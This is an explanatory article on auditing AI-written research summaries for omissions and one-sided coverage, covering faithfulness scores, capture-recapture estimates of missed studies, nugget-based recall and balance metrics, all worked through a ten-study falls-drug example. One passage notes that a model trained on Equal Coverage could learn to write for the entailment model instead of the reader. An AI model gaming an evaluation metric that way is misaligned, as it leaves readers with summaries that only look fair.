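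Grok's collapse may be a scoring error. Santillana warns that when the model that extracts claims hits a usage limit, the software can treat the failure as an explanation containing no facts. This happened during the study and reversed a ranking until Santillana repeated the scoring. Such failures would lower coverage and could easily leave precision unchanged, as in Grok's results. The experiment therefore shows that asking for completeness is unreliable, but it is weaker evidence that asking does harm.

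Santillana repeated the main comparison with 150 American weather records per language, each listing the temperature, wind, chance of rain and sky conditions. Grok had the highest precision of five models in every language, at 0.94 to 0.98, but covered only about half of the facts. In English, DeepSeek had the lowest precision and the highest coverage. In Portuguese it was lowest on both, so low precision doesn't guarantee fuller coverage.

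A model can also score well on both precision and coverage. Santillana trained small models on explanations that stated the key facts, and they reached about 0.99 for precision and 0.97 for coverage. Santillana acknowledges that the models may have learned to copy a template, so the result might not carry over to freer writing.

Racing and weather are unusually easy subjects for this kind of test because the lists are short and nobody disputes which lap a driver stopped on. A question about a drug, by contrast, involves studies that disagree and judgements about which of them matter. The experiment shows that precise explanations can omit a great deal, but it can't show a selection gap because Santillana didn't sort the facts by which side they favoured.

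The checker could also miss invented claims, because it recognised only the types of claim on its list. One model was asked why a driver had held off a rival for two laps. It answered that this helped a teammate, Verstappen, and described the effect on the championship. Neither detail was in the data, but the explanation still got a perfect precision score.

### A near-perfect score with no documents

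An answer can score well on faithfulness even when the model that wrote it had no sources. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions using documents found by five search methods, and again with no documents. The answers scored between 0.893 and 0.902 on DeepEval's faithfulness measure with documents, and 0.978 without them.

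Bal and Puhan call this an artefact of the measure. DeepEval checks for contradictions, and an empty set of documents contains nothing that could contradict a claim. Under Ragas's rule the same claims should score close to zero, because nothing follows from an empty text. The two toolkits could therefore give nearly opposite faithfulness scores for the same claims, so an auditor needs to ask which rule produced a score.

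The problem showed up in other measures. Answer relevancy, which rates how directly an answer addresses the question, was 0.287 without documents and between 0.658 and 0.701 with them. The same model wrote and judged the answers, which might have inflated some scores but wouldn't explain why the answers without documents scored highest on faithfulness.

People are unlikely to run a research tool with no documents by accident, but a narrow search could have a similar, milder effect. If the search in the falls example finds only studies A to F, the claim that the drug prevents falls passes because none of them contradicts it. If the search also finds G to J, the claim should fail. Under DeepEval's rule, missing those four studies can therefore raise the score.

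DeepEval's "contextual recall" estimates whether the retrieved passages contain the information needed to answer the question, so it doesn't measure the summary's coverage either. The best search method in Bal and Puhan's study scored 0.887, but a summary could leave out half of the passages that method retrieved without changing the score.

### What the scores are good for

These scores are meant to catch invented content, and they do so fairly well. Es and colleagues tested whether Ragas could identify which of two answers was more faithful to a Wikipedia page. Its choices matched those of human annotators 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT rated each answer out of ten. The test was easy, since ChatGPT had written one answer with access to the page and the other without it. In a harder test, with real sentences and their citations, ALCE's citation recall matched human judgement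 85.1% of the time.

Readers need faithfulness and citation checks because a citation alone is poor evidence that a sentence is supported. Min and colleagues found that Perplexity attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. An omission audit also needs these checks, because a summary that mentions study G but reports its result backwards hasn't covered that study.

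There is also a case for scoring inventions and omissions separately. If one score fell for both, a developer who saw 0.7 wouldn't know which to fix. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the prompt of a faithfulness judge in use for clinical notes, under which information missing from the note is not an error. That rule seems defensible if someone else is checking for omissions.

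Faithfulness alone doesn't prove that a summary is trustworthy. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the average number of facts and the share of refusals along with the score, which would expose a system that says very little. These figures wouldn't distinguish Summary 1 from Summary 2, because both state four facts.

### Which missing words make a sentence fail

Faithfulness checks can catch omissions within a source when the missing words make the remaining sentence claim more than the source does. The table shows how a strict entailment check should treat five shortened findings about the falls drug.

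| Source | Summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The drug may reduce falls | The drug reduces falls | Fails, because the claim is now certain |
| The drug reduced falls among women over 80 | The drug reduced falls among older people | Fails, because the claim now covers more people |
| The drug reduced falls, and some patients had kidney injuries | The drug reduced falls | Passes |
| The drug reduced falls by 1% | The drug reduced falls | Passes |
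| The drug reduced falls, but no more than exercise classes did | The drug reduced falls | Passes |

The first two summaries omit a limit on the claim. The last three omit a separate fact, and what is left still follows from the source. A reader deciding whether to take the drug would probably need those facts more than the limits.

The diabetes summary that Peters and Chin-Yee discuss omits both the limits on its claim and a null result on body mass index. A strict check could reject the claim as too broad. If someone restored all the limits, the claim would pass, but the summary would still leave out the null result.

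Even the first kind is hard to catch. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues removed pieces of the evidence for a claim and tested whether fact-checking models detected that the rest was no longer enough. The models did so 63% of the time when a date was missing, but only 21% when the missing piece was an adverbial modifier, such as "rarely" or "in most cases". Such modifiers often qualify medical findings. The experiment removed words from the evidence, whereas a summariser drops them from the claim, and current models are much stronger. DeepEval's default settings might also pass the first example in the table, because "may reduce" in the source doesn't contradict "reduces" in the summary.

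Checkers can also leave out context. Many select a few relevant sentences from the source for each claim, because reading everything would be slow. *VeriTrail* (2025), which presents a tool for tracing unsupported claims, reviews samples of the tool's errors and describes a case where the model picked the right evidence but missed the wider context needed to interpret it. If a trial report states the benefit on its first page and mentions on its ninth that all the patients lived in nursing homes, the summary and its checker could both miss the detail about nursing homes.

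Checking claims one at a time also misses what they suggest together. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) builds test texts from television and book plots in which the individual claims are correct but the overall story is wrong. A summary of the falls trials could mislead in the same way with two true sentences: "Study G found no benefit. It used a low dose." Readers will assume that the dose explains the result. If study A found a benefit at the same dose, the summary has left out the fact that would correct this assumption, but both sentences still pass every check.

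## How can an auditor list and score what should have been included?

To find what a summary leaves out, an auditor has to mark which facts in the evidence inventory appear in the summary. Santillana could calculate an inventory for a Formula 1 race, but for a question about a drug, someone has to find the studies and decide which findings matter.

### Where the facts come from

The quickest way to list what a summary should have included is to start from a fixed set of documents. Dejl and colleagues do this, assuming that the set contains all the key information along with some irrelevant material. For a cited summary, the obvious set is the pages the agent fetched, if the auditor has the logs, but this set leaves out anything the search missed.

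The search can miss much of what a summary should include. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts checked what a standard RAG system had retrieved for 200 medical questions. Each question came with a list of statements that a correct answer must include. The system's 16 top-ranked passages contained information for only 33% of those statements. An inventory built from these passages would have lacked two-thirds of the essential facts, so a summary that repeated everything in them would have looked complete. Research agents that search repeatedly may well do better.

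The second option is to run an independent search under a written protocol that states the question, the databases, the search terms, the cut-off date and the rules for which studies count. If the rules aren't written first, the auditor may be tempted to dismiss a study as too small after noticing that the summary ignored it. For the falls drug, the protocol should include searches for harms as well as for falls, or the auditor may repeat the agent's mistake of looking only for benefits. This option takes the most work, but it can find a study that every AI system missed.

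An auditor can also put the same question to several systems and pool their sources. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has long used such pools. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the latest round, NIST's assessors judged documents from up to three search submissions per research group. Pooling takes little work, but it works only if the systems miss different sources. Alemohammad and colleagues found that models from different companies largely favour the same papers, which is a reason to add at least one human search to the pool.

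### Estimating what two searches both missed

An auditor who runs two searches can use their overlap to estimate roughly how many studies both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch have marks.

*No one data source captures all*, a study of unreported maternal deaths in Indonesia, gives the formula:

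N = n1 × n2 / m

N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the numbers found in the first and second searches, and m is the number found in both. The reasoning is that if the first search found 80% of what the second one found, it probably found about 80% of everything.

Suppose the first search for studies of the falls drug finds A to H, and the second finds E to I. The first search found 8 studies (n1), the second found 5 (n2), and 4 appear in both (m), so the estimated total N is 8 × 5 / 4 = 10. The two searches found nine different studies between them, so by this estimate one is missing, which is correct (study J).

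When the numbers are small, a single study can change the estimate. If the second search had found D instead of I, all five of its studies would also have been in the first, and the formula would have given 8 × 5 / 5 = 8, meaning nothing was missing, even though both searches would have missed I and J. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a variant called Chapman's formula, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which still gives an answer when no study appears in both searches.

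The method also depends on assumptions that literature searches often break. *Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists*, which estimated how many bicycle crashes were missing from New Zealand's records, lists four. Applied to a search for studies, they are:

- No studies appear or disappear between the two searches.
- The auditor can tell when two papers describe the same study.
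- The searches are independent, so a study found by one is no more likely to be found by the other.
- Every study is equally easy to find.

The last two are the main problem. Two searches that use the same index will tend to find the same prominent studies, and the large overlap will make the evidence look nearly complete, which could easily hide a bias. Suppose both searches find the six studies that reported a benefit, and the first also finds study G and the second study H. Then N is 7 × 7 / 6, or about 8.2, and the auditor already has eight. The search looks finished, but I and J are missing, and both found no benefit.

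Estimating the two groups separately helps a little. For the studies that found a benefit, Chapman's formula gives six, so none is missing. For the null results, it gives (2 × 2 / 1) − 1 = 3, and the auditor has two. The true number is four, but the estimate still points to null results as the kind of study to look for. With so few studies, the estimate does little more than justify further searching.

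Reviewers of medical research already use capture-recapture. According to *Roles for librarians in systematic reviews*, librarians have used it to estimate how many studies a planned review might find. Others have estimated how many articles a finished review missed, and *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two cases in which the answer depended heavily on the statistical model:

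| Review | Missing articles, model chosen by hand | Missing articles, model built by an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing blocked bile-duct stents | 82 (95% interval 52 to 128) | 127 (86 to 186) |
| Iron overload in sickle cell disease | 140 (116 to 168) | 188 (159 to 223) |

Both models estimate that dozens of articles were missing, so an auditor can use the method as a warning that an inventory is incomplete. The exact number is not very reliable, and it doesn't show what the missing articles found.

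### Nuggets, or the facts a good answer needs

Once the auditor has the documents, someone must turn them into a list of facts. NIST's assessors have done this since 2003 by writing down "nuggets", facts that they can mark as present in or absent from an answer. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the procedure with a program called AutoNuggetizer, which uses GPT-4o for three steps:

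1. The model works through the documents that seem related to the question and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets, each no longer than 12 words.
2. It grades each nugget as "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is worthwhile but not essential. The program keeps the top 20.
3. It compares the list with an answer and labels each nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported.

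The main score is the fraction of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports, with partially supported nuggets counted as unsupported.

One test question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, in which Europeans shipped enslaved people to the Americas. The paper prints five of the nuggets for this question, four of them vital. A sample answer fully stated two of the vital nuggets (that rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans, and that their involvement was crucial to the scale of the trade). It partly stated that they exchanged slaves for firearms, and left out that they waged wars to capture more. On these four nuggets, the answer would score 2/4.

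Pradeep and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human ones for 45 sets of answers from research teams, on 56 questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of systems the same way and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. When people had edited the model's list and matched the nuggets themselves, tau was 0.887 for the systems' average scores, so the two methods ordered about 94% of pairs the same way. When people had written the list from scratch, tau was 0.727, or about 86% of pairs.

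Agreement was much weaker for single questions. Within a question, tau averaged 0.490 against the edited lists, which means about three pairs in four were ranked the same way, compared with two in four for random guessing. Pradeep and colleagues call their framework inadequate for finding faults in individual answers. Auditors could therefore use fully automatic scores to compare several products, but should not rely on them to show that a particular summary is incomplete.

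It works better to have people edit the list and the model do only the matching. With this split, tau for single questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662. Editing a list took about an hour per question, compared with two and a half hours to write one. Only the matching grows with the number of summaries, so it makes sense to spend human time on the list.

The 2025 round used longer questions and had several models propose nuggets. People assessed answers to 22 of the questions. The table shows the four systems that did best on vital nuggets when people edited the list and did the matching:

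| System | People edit the list and match | People edit the list, model matches | Model lists and matches, people choose documents | Model does everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| uema2lab_B4 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| combined | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The best system fully stated only 39% of the vital nuggets. Answers could not exceed 400 words, so some omissions were probably unavoidable.

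The first two columns use the same edited lists, so comparing them shows the effect of replacing human matching with a model's. Upadhyay and colleagues give both scores for 20 systems. The average rises from about 0.25 to about 0.34, but only 14 of the 190 possible pairs of systems change order. The model's matching is therefore fairly reliable for ranking systems, but not for estimating how much each one included. The model was stricter than the human assessors in 2024 and more lenient in 2025, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction. A better plan would be to match a sample by hand and measure the difference.

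Upadhyay and colleagues found the weakest agreement on vital nuggets when models did every step, including choosing the documents. Judging relevance seems especially hard to automate. In a separate task, research teams' systems graded documents from 0 to 4, and the best one matched a human assessor's grade only about a third of the time.

The 2025 round had a second score, which could hide a slant. The organisers divided each question into sub-topics and counted a sub-topic as covered if the answer fully stated at least one of its nuggets. By this measure, Kun-Third covered 70% of the sub-topics. For the falls drug, "Does it prevent falls?" would be one sub-topic. A summary would cover it by reporting the benefit in study A, even if it left out all four studies that found no benefit.

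AutoNuggetizer's prompt may introduce another bias by telling the model to prefer nuggets that "provide more interesting information". A trial that found no effect is rarely the most interesting item in a set of documents, so the list might favour positive results. This is a guess, since neither paper sorts its nuggets by the direction of the finding, but an auditor who copies the prompt should probably delete that instruction.

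### Three ways to compare a summary with its sources

Dejl and colleagues do not limit the number of facts on the list. Their score is:

S = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

They tested three methods of finding the covered and missing facts, all of which use language models.

The first builds a graph of entailments. A model splits the summary and the documents into atomic claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense by itself, and discards document claims that seem irrelevant to the question. It then checks pairs of claims for entailment. A fact counts as covered if a claim in the summary entails it, directly or through a chain of other claims. The graph also shows the shortest list of additions that would make the summary complete, since adding a specific fact also covers any vaguer ones that follow from it.

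The number of comparisons grows quickly. With *r* claims in the summary and *c* in the documents, the method makes 2*rc* + *c*(*c* − 1) comparisons. A four-claim summary of the 11 falls facts needs 88 + 110 = 198, and a 40-claim summary of 1,000 facts needs over a million.

In the second method, a model writes questions that cover the content of the summary and the documents, drops the irrelevant ones, and answers the rest from each text separately. It then compares the answers. For example, if the question is "Did the drug reduce falls?", the model might find "yes" in study A and "no" in study G. If the summary supports only "yes", "no" goes on the list of missing facts. This method needs fewer comparisons because the model only compares answers to the same question.

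The third method is to give a model the question, the documents and the summary together and ask it to list which relevant facts the summary covers and which it misses.

Dejl and colleagues tested each method with five open models on two collections of conflicting texts. WikiContradict contains pairs of Wikipedia passages that contradict each other, along with 1,200 answers that people had labelled as using both passages, one or neither. A method passed if it gave a score of 1 to answers that used both passages, between 0 and 1 to those that used one, and 0 to those that used neither. In ConflictBank, one text supports a true statement and three support a false alternative. The researchers treated each statement as an answer and checked whether it scored higher against the texts that supported it than against the others.

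| Method | Best average over both collections | Fully correct lists in a human check of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | below the other two | 48% |
| Questions and answers | 0.81 | 66% |
| Direct comparison | 0.85 | 88% |

The entailment graph did worse than the other two methods with every model on both collections. On WikiContradict, direct comparison beat the question-and-answer method with four of the five models, and there was no significant difference with the fifth. On ConflictBank, the question-and-answer method did better with three models and direct comparison with one.

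The simplest method probably did well because the model could read everything in context. The entailment graph compares single sentences out of context, and it often labelled a covered fact as missing or the reverse. In both of the longer methods, a fact that the model fails to extract or wrongly discards also never reaches the comparison.

When the researchers changed the model, direct comparison's average varied about five times as much as the question method's (a standard deviation of 0.044 against 0.009). They also reviewed some ConflictBank results and found that direct comparison sometimes failed to match a fact in a long text with the same fact in different words. It produces only two lists, without the graph or paired answers that would show an auditor why it called a fact missing. Someone who has to defend an accusation of bias might reasonably accept a lower score to have that record.

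These tests set a fairly low bar for an audit. On WikiContradict, any score between 0 and 1 passes for an answer that used one of the two passages, so 0.1 and 0.9 count as equally correct. Passing shows that a method can detect that something is missing, but not that it can measure how much. The human check was stricter, since a single wrong fact made the whole list count as wrong, but it covered only 50 examples with two passages each.

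The methods also give different completeness scores to the same model's answers. Dejl and colleagues had five models answer 500 Reddit questions using three web texts per question, and told them to include all differing viewpoints. Both methods ranked gpt-oss-120b first, but it scored 0.71 with the question-and-answer method and 0.83 with direct comparison. A coverage score therefore means little unless the auditor names the method that produced it.

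None of the three methods accounts for whether a source is reliable. In ConflictBank, an answer that gives only the true statement is supposed to count as incomplete, because three other texts contradict that statement. Dejl and colleagues acknowledge that a model could lose points for leaving out misinformation, so auditors need to vet the documents before scoring.

### Learning importance from past writers

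AutoNuggetizer and Dejl's methods use a model to judge which facts matter. OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues' detector for hospital summaries, instead learns this from what clinicians have written in the past.

GPT-5-mini labelled 2.9 million sentences from patients' notes by whether their content appeared in the summaries clinicians had written. A much smaller model then learned to predict those labels. For a new patient, it ranks every sentence in the notes by how likely a clinician would be to include it. A language model checks whether the AI summary covers the top 100 sentences, and the program lists any that are missing.

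The researchers ran OmitEHR on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared it with a second program in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of each sentence. For each summary, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each program without knowing which program they came from.

| Result per summary | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
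| Omissions confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed in 24 of the 25 summaries, compared with 12 for the other program. It cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, depending on which model checked coverage. Having the same model judge importance too cost about six times as much.

Clinicians' past choices therefore seem a better guide than a model's opinion, at least for this purpose. But the clinicians saw a model-written explanation of each candidate, which may have influenced them. They also saw no decoys, such as sentences the summary already covered, so nobody knows how readily they would have confirmed a false omission.

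The study also can't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because measuring that would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per patient. The number could be large, because the program checks only the top 100 sentences. Across the 750 admissions held back for testing, those 100 included on average only 52% of the sentences that GPT-5-mini had linked to the clinicians' summaries.

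Learning from past writers could also hide a bias. If clinicians habitually left out patients' complaints about side effects, the model would learn to treat such complaints as unimportant, and an AI summary that left them out would pass the audit. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may omit important information, but they did not test whether the omissions were biased in one direction.

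The muscle disease literature that Greenberg studied shows the risk of training a detector on old summaries. By his account, the field's review articles never mentioned the critical results. A detector trained on those reviews would have ranked the critical results near the bottom, and an AI summary that ignored them would have looked complete. Before training a detector, an auditor should therefore take a sample of the old summaries, grade the facts in their sources for importance, and check whether the writers kept favourable and adverse facts at similar rates. If they didn't, the detector needs different training data.

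Some detectors look for omissions without judging importance. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that represents the words of a French medical report and its summary as points in space, with similar words close together. Words from the report that lie far from everything in the summary suggest an omission. The program runs on an ordinary laptop processor, and its F1 score was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best GPT-based method.

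The test was easy, however, because the researchers created omissions by deleting about half of each report's sentences at random before a model summarised it. An auditor looking for bias is more likely to face a summary that left out one sentence for a reason. The method also works word by word, so it would probably struggle with null results, since "The drug reduced falls" and "the drug did not reduce falls" contain almost the same words.

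### The score for the ten falls studies

Summary 1 includes the benefits in studies A to D. Summary 2 includes the benefits in A and B and the null results in G and H. Each covers four of the 11 facts in the inventory, so both score 0.36.

Coverage therefore can't distinguish bias from brevity. Both summaries left out most of the evidence, and coverage gives them the same score. A developer could raise Summary 1's score to 6/11 (0.55), above Summary 2's, by adding the benefits in E and F, and the summary would still contain no adverse facts.

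The inventory itself can also tilt the result. The table shows how the same two summaries would score under four versions of the list.

| Inventory | Facts | Summary 1 | Summary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list | 11 | 4/11 (0.36) | 4/11 (0.36) |
| The auditor's search missed studies G to J | 7 | 4/7 (0.57) | 2/7 (0.29) |
| A relevance filter deleted the kidney injury | 10 | 4/10 (0.40) | 4/10 (0.40) |
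| Studies with the same finding count as one fact | 3 | 1/3 (0.33) | 2/3 (0.67) |

The second row is the most worrying because it shows how a poor search could lead an auditor to reward bias. If the search missed the four null results, the one-sided summary would score twice as high as the balanced one. Summary 2 would get no credit for reporting G and H, because they would not be on the auditor's list.

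Relevance filters can do similar damage less visibly. Dejl and colleagues have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the user's question, and keep those that score at least 3.5. A fact that would suit a longer answer but isn't necessary for a concise one gets a 3, so the filter deletes it. In one of their examples, a user asks how far an Airbus A380 can fly, and the aircraft's safety record gets a 2, which is sensible for a question about range. But for the question "Does this drug prevent falls?", the same rule could easily delete the kidney injury, and no summary would lose a point for leaving it out. Asking "Should I take this drug to prevent falls?" would make the harm relevant. An auditor should also read the deleted facts and check whether more of them are adverse than favourable.

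In the last row, the auditor merges matching findings, as Dejl and colleagues' first two methods can do when the claims don't name the study. The 11 facts become three: the drug reduced falls, it did not reduce falls, and it injured some patients' kidneys. Summary 2 now scores twice as high as Summary 1, which seems fairer. But the list no longer shows that six studies found a benefit and four didn't. If 40 studies had found no benefit, a summary could get full credit for that fact by mentioning one of them.

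All of these scores also give every fact the same weight. A third summary that reported the benefits in A, B and C and the kidney injury would also cover four of the 11 facts, although many patients would find it more useful than the other two. If the injury counted three times as much as any other fact, the third summary would score 6/13 (0.46) and the others 4/13 (0.31). The auditor would have to choose that weight before seeing the summaries, and people may not agree on how serious an injury is.

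The "vital" and "okay" grades are a simple form of weighting, but they can make the score less likely to catch a serious omission. In the example about African rulers, the model graded the fact that the trade increased slavery within Africa as only "okay", presumably because the question asked what the rulers did, not what resulted. The main score ignores "okay" nuggets. If a model graded the kidney injury the same way, a summary could leave it out and still get a perfect score.

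## How can balance between opposing sides be scored?

The two summaries of the falls drug get the same coverage score, because each states 4 of the 11 facts in the inventory. Scoring balance also requires knowing which side each source is on. Researchers have built several balance scores for summaries of reviews, news and debates. Most sort the sources or their content into groups, measure how the summary treats each group, and compare the result with a target. Unlike DeepTRACE's yes/no test for one-sided answers, these scores show how lopsided a summary is. But each target reflects a view of fairness, and people disagree about which view is right.

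### Distance from a target split

Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, wanted summaries that answer debatable questions, such as whether law school is worth it, from about ten documents that disagree. Their system questions the documents one at a time and collects the arguments in an outline before it writes anything. To score the results, they use the summary's own citations. The first measure is the share of the documents that the summary cites. The second takes each document's known stance, yes or no, and measures how far the cited stances are from a target split, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

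D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a stance's share of the cited documents, q is its share in the target, and the sum runs over the stances. A stance with no citations adds zero. The result, measured in nats, is 0 when the two sets of shares match and grows as they differ more.

Balepur and colleagues measure from the split of cited stances to the target split. Measuring in the opposite order would give an infinite score to any summary that cited only one side.

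They use two targets, an even split and the split in the whole collection. In the falls example, six of the ten studies found a benefit, so the collection's split is 60/40. Summary 1 cites only studies that found a benefit, so it is ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 from an even split and ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 from the collection's split.

| Measure | Summary 1 (A, B, C, D) | Summary 2 (A, B, G, H) | A summary citing all ten |
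|---|---|---|---|
| Share of documents cited | 4/10 | 4/10 | 10/10 |
| Distance from an even split | 0.69 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Distance from the collection's split | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0 |

Both distances clearly separate the two summaries. However, the last column shows that a summary citing all the studies scores slightly worse against an even split than one that leaves out six.

Balepur and colleagues compared their system with simpler ones, all using a GPT-4 model from 2023 and all told to use as many documents as possible. These are the results for three-paragraph summaries of 183 debates:

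| System | Documents cited | Distance from even | Documents cited per paragraph | Distance from even per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoDS | 87% | 0.07 | 61% | 0.13 |
| Summarise each document, then merge | 79% | 0.09 | 36% | 0.30 |
| All documents in one prompt | 59% | 0.21 | 28% | 0.43 |

Whole summaries were much better balanced than their individual paragraphs, which matters if people read only the paragraph they care about. But some of the difference between systems comes from how many documents they cite. Three studies picked at random from the ten falls trials would be 0.18 from an even split on average, and six would be 0.06. The single-prompt system cited about three documents per paragraph and MoDS about six, so the number of citations alone could explain perhaps 0.12 of the 0.3 gap between them. An auditor should compare a short summary with random selections of the same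 number of studies before calling it biased.

Human ratings were consistent with the distances. On a five-point scale for balance, people rated whole summaries of these debates 4.03 for MoDS and 3.55 for the single-prompt system. For paragraphs, the ratings were 3.84 and 2.78.

### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, don't rely on citations. Their Equal Coverage score rests on the principle that a document's chance of being covered shouldn't depend on which side it takes. They calculate it in four steps:

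1. GPT-3.5 splits the summary into sentences that each state one fact, and the program drops sentences that repeat each other.
2. An entailment model estimates the probability that a document entails each sentence. It reads the document in chunks of 100 words and keeps the highest probability.
3. A document's coverage is the average of these probabilities over the summary's sentences. A group's coverage is the average over its documents.
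4. Equal Coverage is the average gap, ignoring plus and minus signs, between each group's coverage and the coverage of all the documents together. Zero is fairest.

Each sentence in Summary 1 names one study, so only that study entails it. Studies A to D each have a coverage of 1/4, and the other six have 0. Mean coverage is therefore 0.167 for the studies that found a benefit, 0 for those that didn't and 0.1 overall, so Equal Coverage is (0.067 + 0.1)/2 = 0.083. Summary 2 scores 0.021.

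These numbers depend heavily on wording. If Summary 1 said only "The drug reduced falls", all six positive studies would entail it and the score would rise to 0.5. A more useful sentence, "Six of the ten trials found fewer falls", causes a worse problem because no single trial entails it, so a strict model would count none of them as support. A summary that no document supports gets a perfect 0, so the score is meaningful only alongside a faithfulness check.

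Equal Coverage also ignores the direction of errors, so a system that always favours one side can have the same average score as one that errs both ways. Coverage Parity distinguishes them by pooling the documents from every topic and averaging each group's signed gaps, so that opposite errors cancel. It then takes the absolute value of each group's average and averages these values over the groups.

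Suppose two systems each summarise the evidence on two drugs, and both drugs have the same ten results as the falls drug. The first system reports four of the benefits for each drug, as Summary 1 does. The second system reports four of the benefits for one drug and only the four null results for the other.

| System | Average Equal Coverage | Coverage Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the benefit both times | 0.083 | 0.083 |
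| Favours the benefit once and the null results once | 0.104 | 0.021 |

The consistently slanted system scores as fairer under Equal Coverage but as less fair under Coverage Parity. An auditor who suspects a bias needs Coverage Parity, while Equal Coverage is more useful to a reader who sees only one summary.

When Li and colleagues applied Coverage Parity to 13 language models, all 13 over-represented negative product reviews. All 13 also over-represented left-leaning tweets, but for news articles, ten over-represented the right and three over-represented the centre. The gaps were small. For the reviews, they ranged from 0.008 to 0.022, and a program that picked sentences at random scored 0.008. The models are from 2024 or earlier.

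The most useful result for auditors is that, on product reviews, the models tended to over-represent whichever opinion most of the documents held. If most of an auditor's test questions have a favourable majority, a system that just follows the majority will look biased towards good news. Li and colleagues therefore balanced their test sets so that each side held the majority equally often.

There is little evidence that people share this idea of fairness. In 25 cases where Equal Coverage disagreed with an older score based on proportions, human raters sided with Equal Coverage in 17, and the raters agreed only moderately with each other. Even so, *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) trained three small models to prefer summaries with better Equal Coverage, giving more weight to those that corrected a bias across the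 whole collection. Coverage Parity for Llama 3.1 improved from 0.0130 to 0.0050. A model trained this way could learn to write for the entailment model instead of the reader, so an audit of it should use a different score.

"Coverage" is also a misleading name. The entailment model checks whether the document supports the summary's sentences, not whether the summary includes the document's findings. A study that supports every sentence can get full credit, however much of it the summary leaves out. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested scoring methods on 370 summaries built to include a known share of their sources' main points. Scores from SummaC, an entailment-based checker for finding inconsistencies, barely correlated with that share (0.028), while scores from a language model asked directly about coverage correlated with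 it at 0.707.

### Other distances and other labels

The Wasserstein distance, which Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) prefer in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, is an alternative to KL divergence for comparing two splits. It measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. With two stances, it is the difference in shares, so Summary 1 is 0.4 from the collection's split and Summary 2 is 0.1. A difference of 0.4 is easier to explain to a developer than 0.51 nats, and the distance stays finite whichever split comes first.

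One study gave 13 open models sets of articles on 181 news events and scored the summaries against two targets, one even and one proportional. For the even target, a classifier labels each sentence left, centre or right, and the score is the gap between the largest and smallest shares. For the proportional target, the score compares the classifier's result for the whole summary with the mix of articles the model received. Models that did well on the proportional target tended to do worse on the even one, so a developer can't simply optimise both.

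When the input contained equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, centrist content made up only 4% to 22% of the summaries, instead of a third. This shortfall may partly come from the classifier that labelled the summaries based on their text. The articles' labels come from ratings of their publishers instead, so a classifier that rarely assigns "centre" would produce the same shortfall even if the summaries were fair. Running the classifier on the original articles would show how much of the gap is real.

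They also found that prompts asking for fairness made all three model families mention fewer of the people, places and organisations in the sources. Asking for balance can therefore make a summary leave out facts.

Balance can also be scored using labels other than stances. In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) audited summaries of contact-centre calls. A language model labels the transcript and the summary on 15 dimensions, including the topic and who is speaking. One score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of labels. It compares each set with the average of the two, so it never becomes infinite. The other score is the percentage of labels in the transcript that are missing from the summary. They tested 20 models on 2,500 real calls and found biases in every model.

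Topic labels could catch an omission that stance labels miss. If an auditor labelled the falls studies by topic, "falls" and "harms" would both appear in the sources, but only "falls" would appear in either summary. The missing "harms" label would lead the auditor to the omitted kidney injury. Topic labels wouldn't reveal that Summary 1 left out the null results, because those share a topic with the benefits, so an auditor needs both kinds of label.

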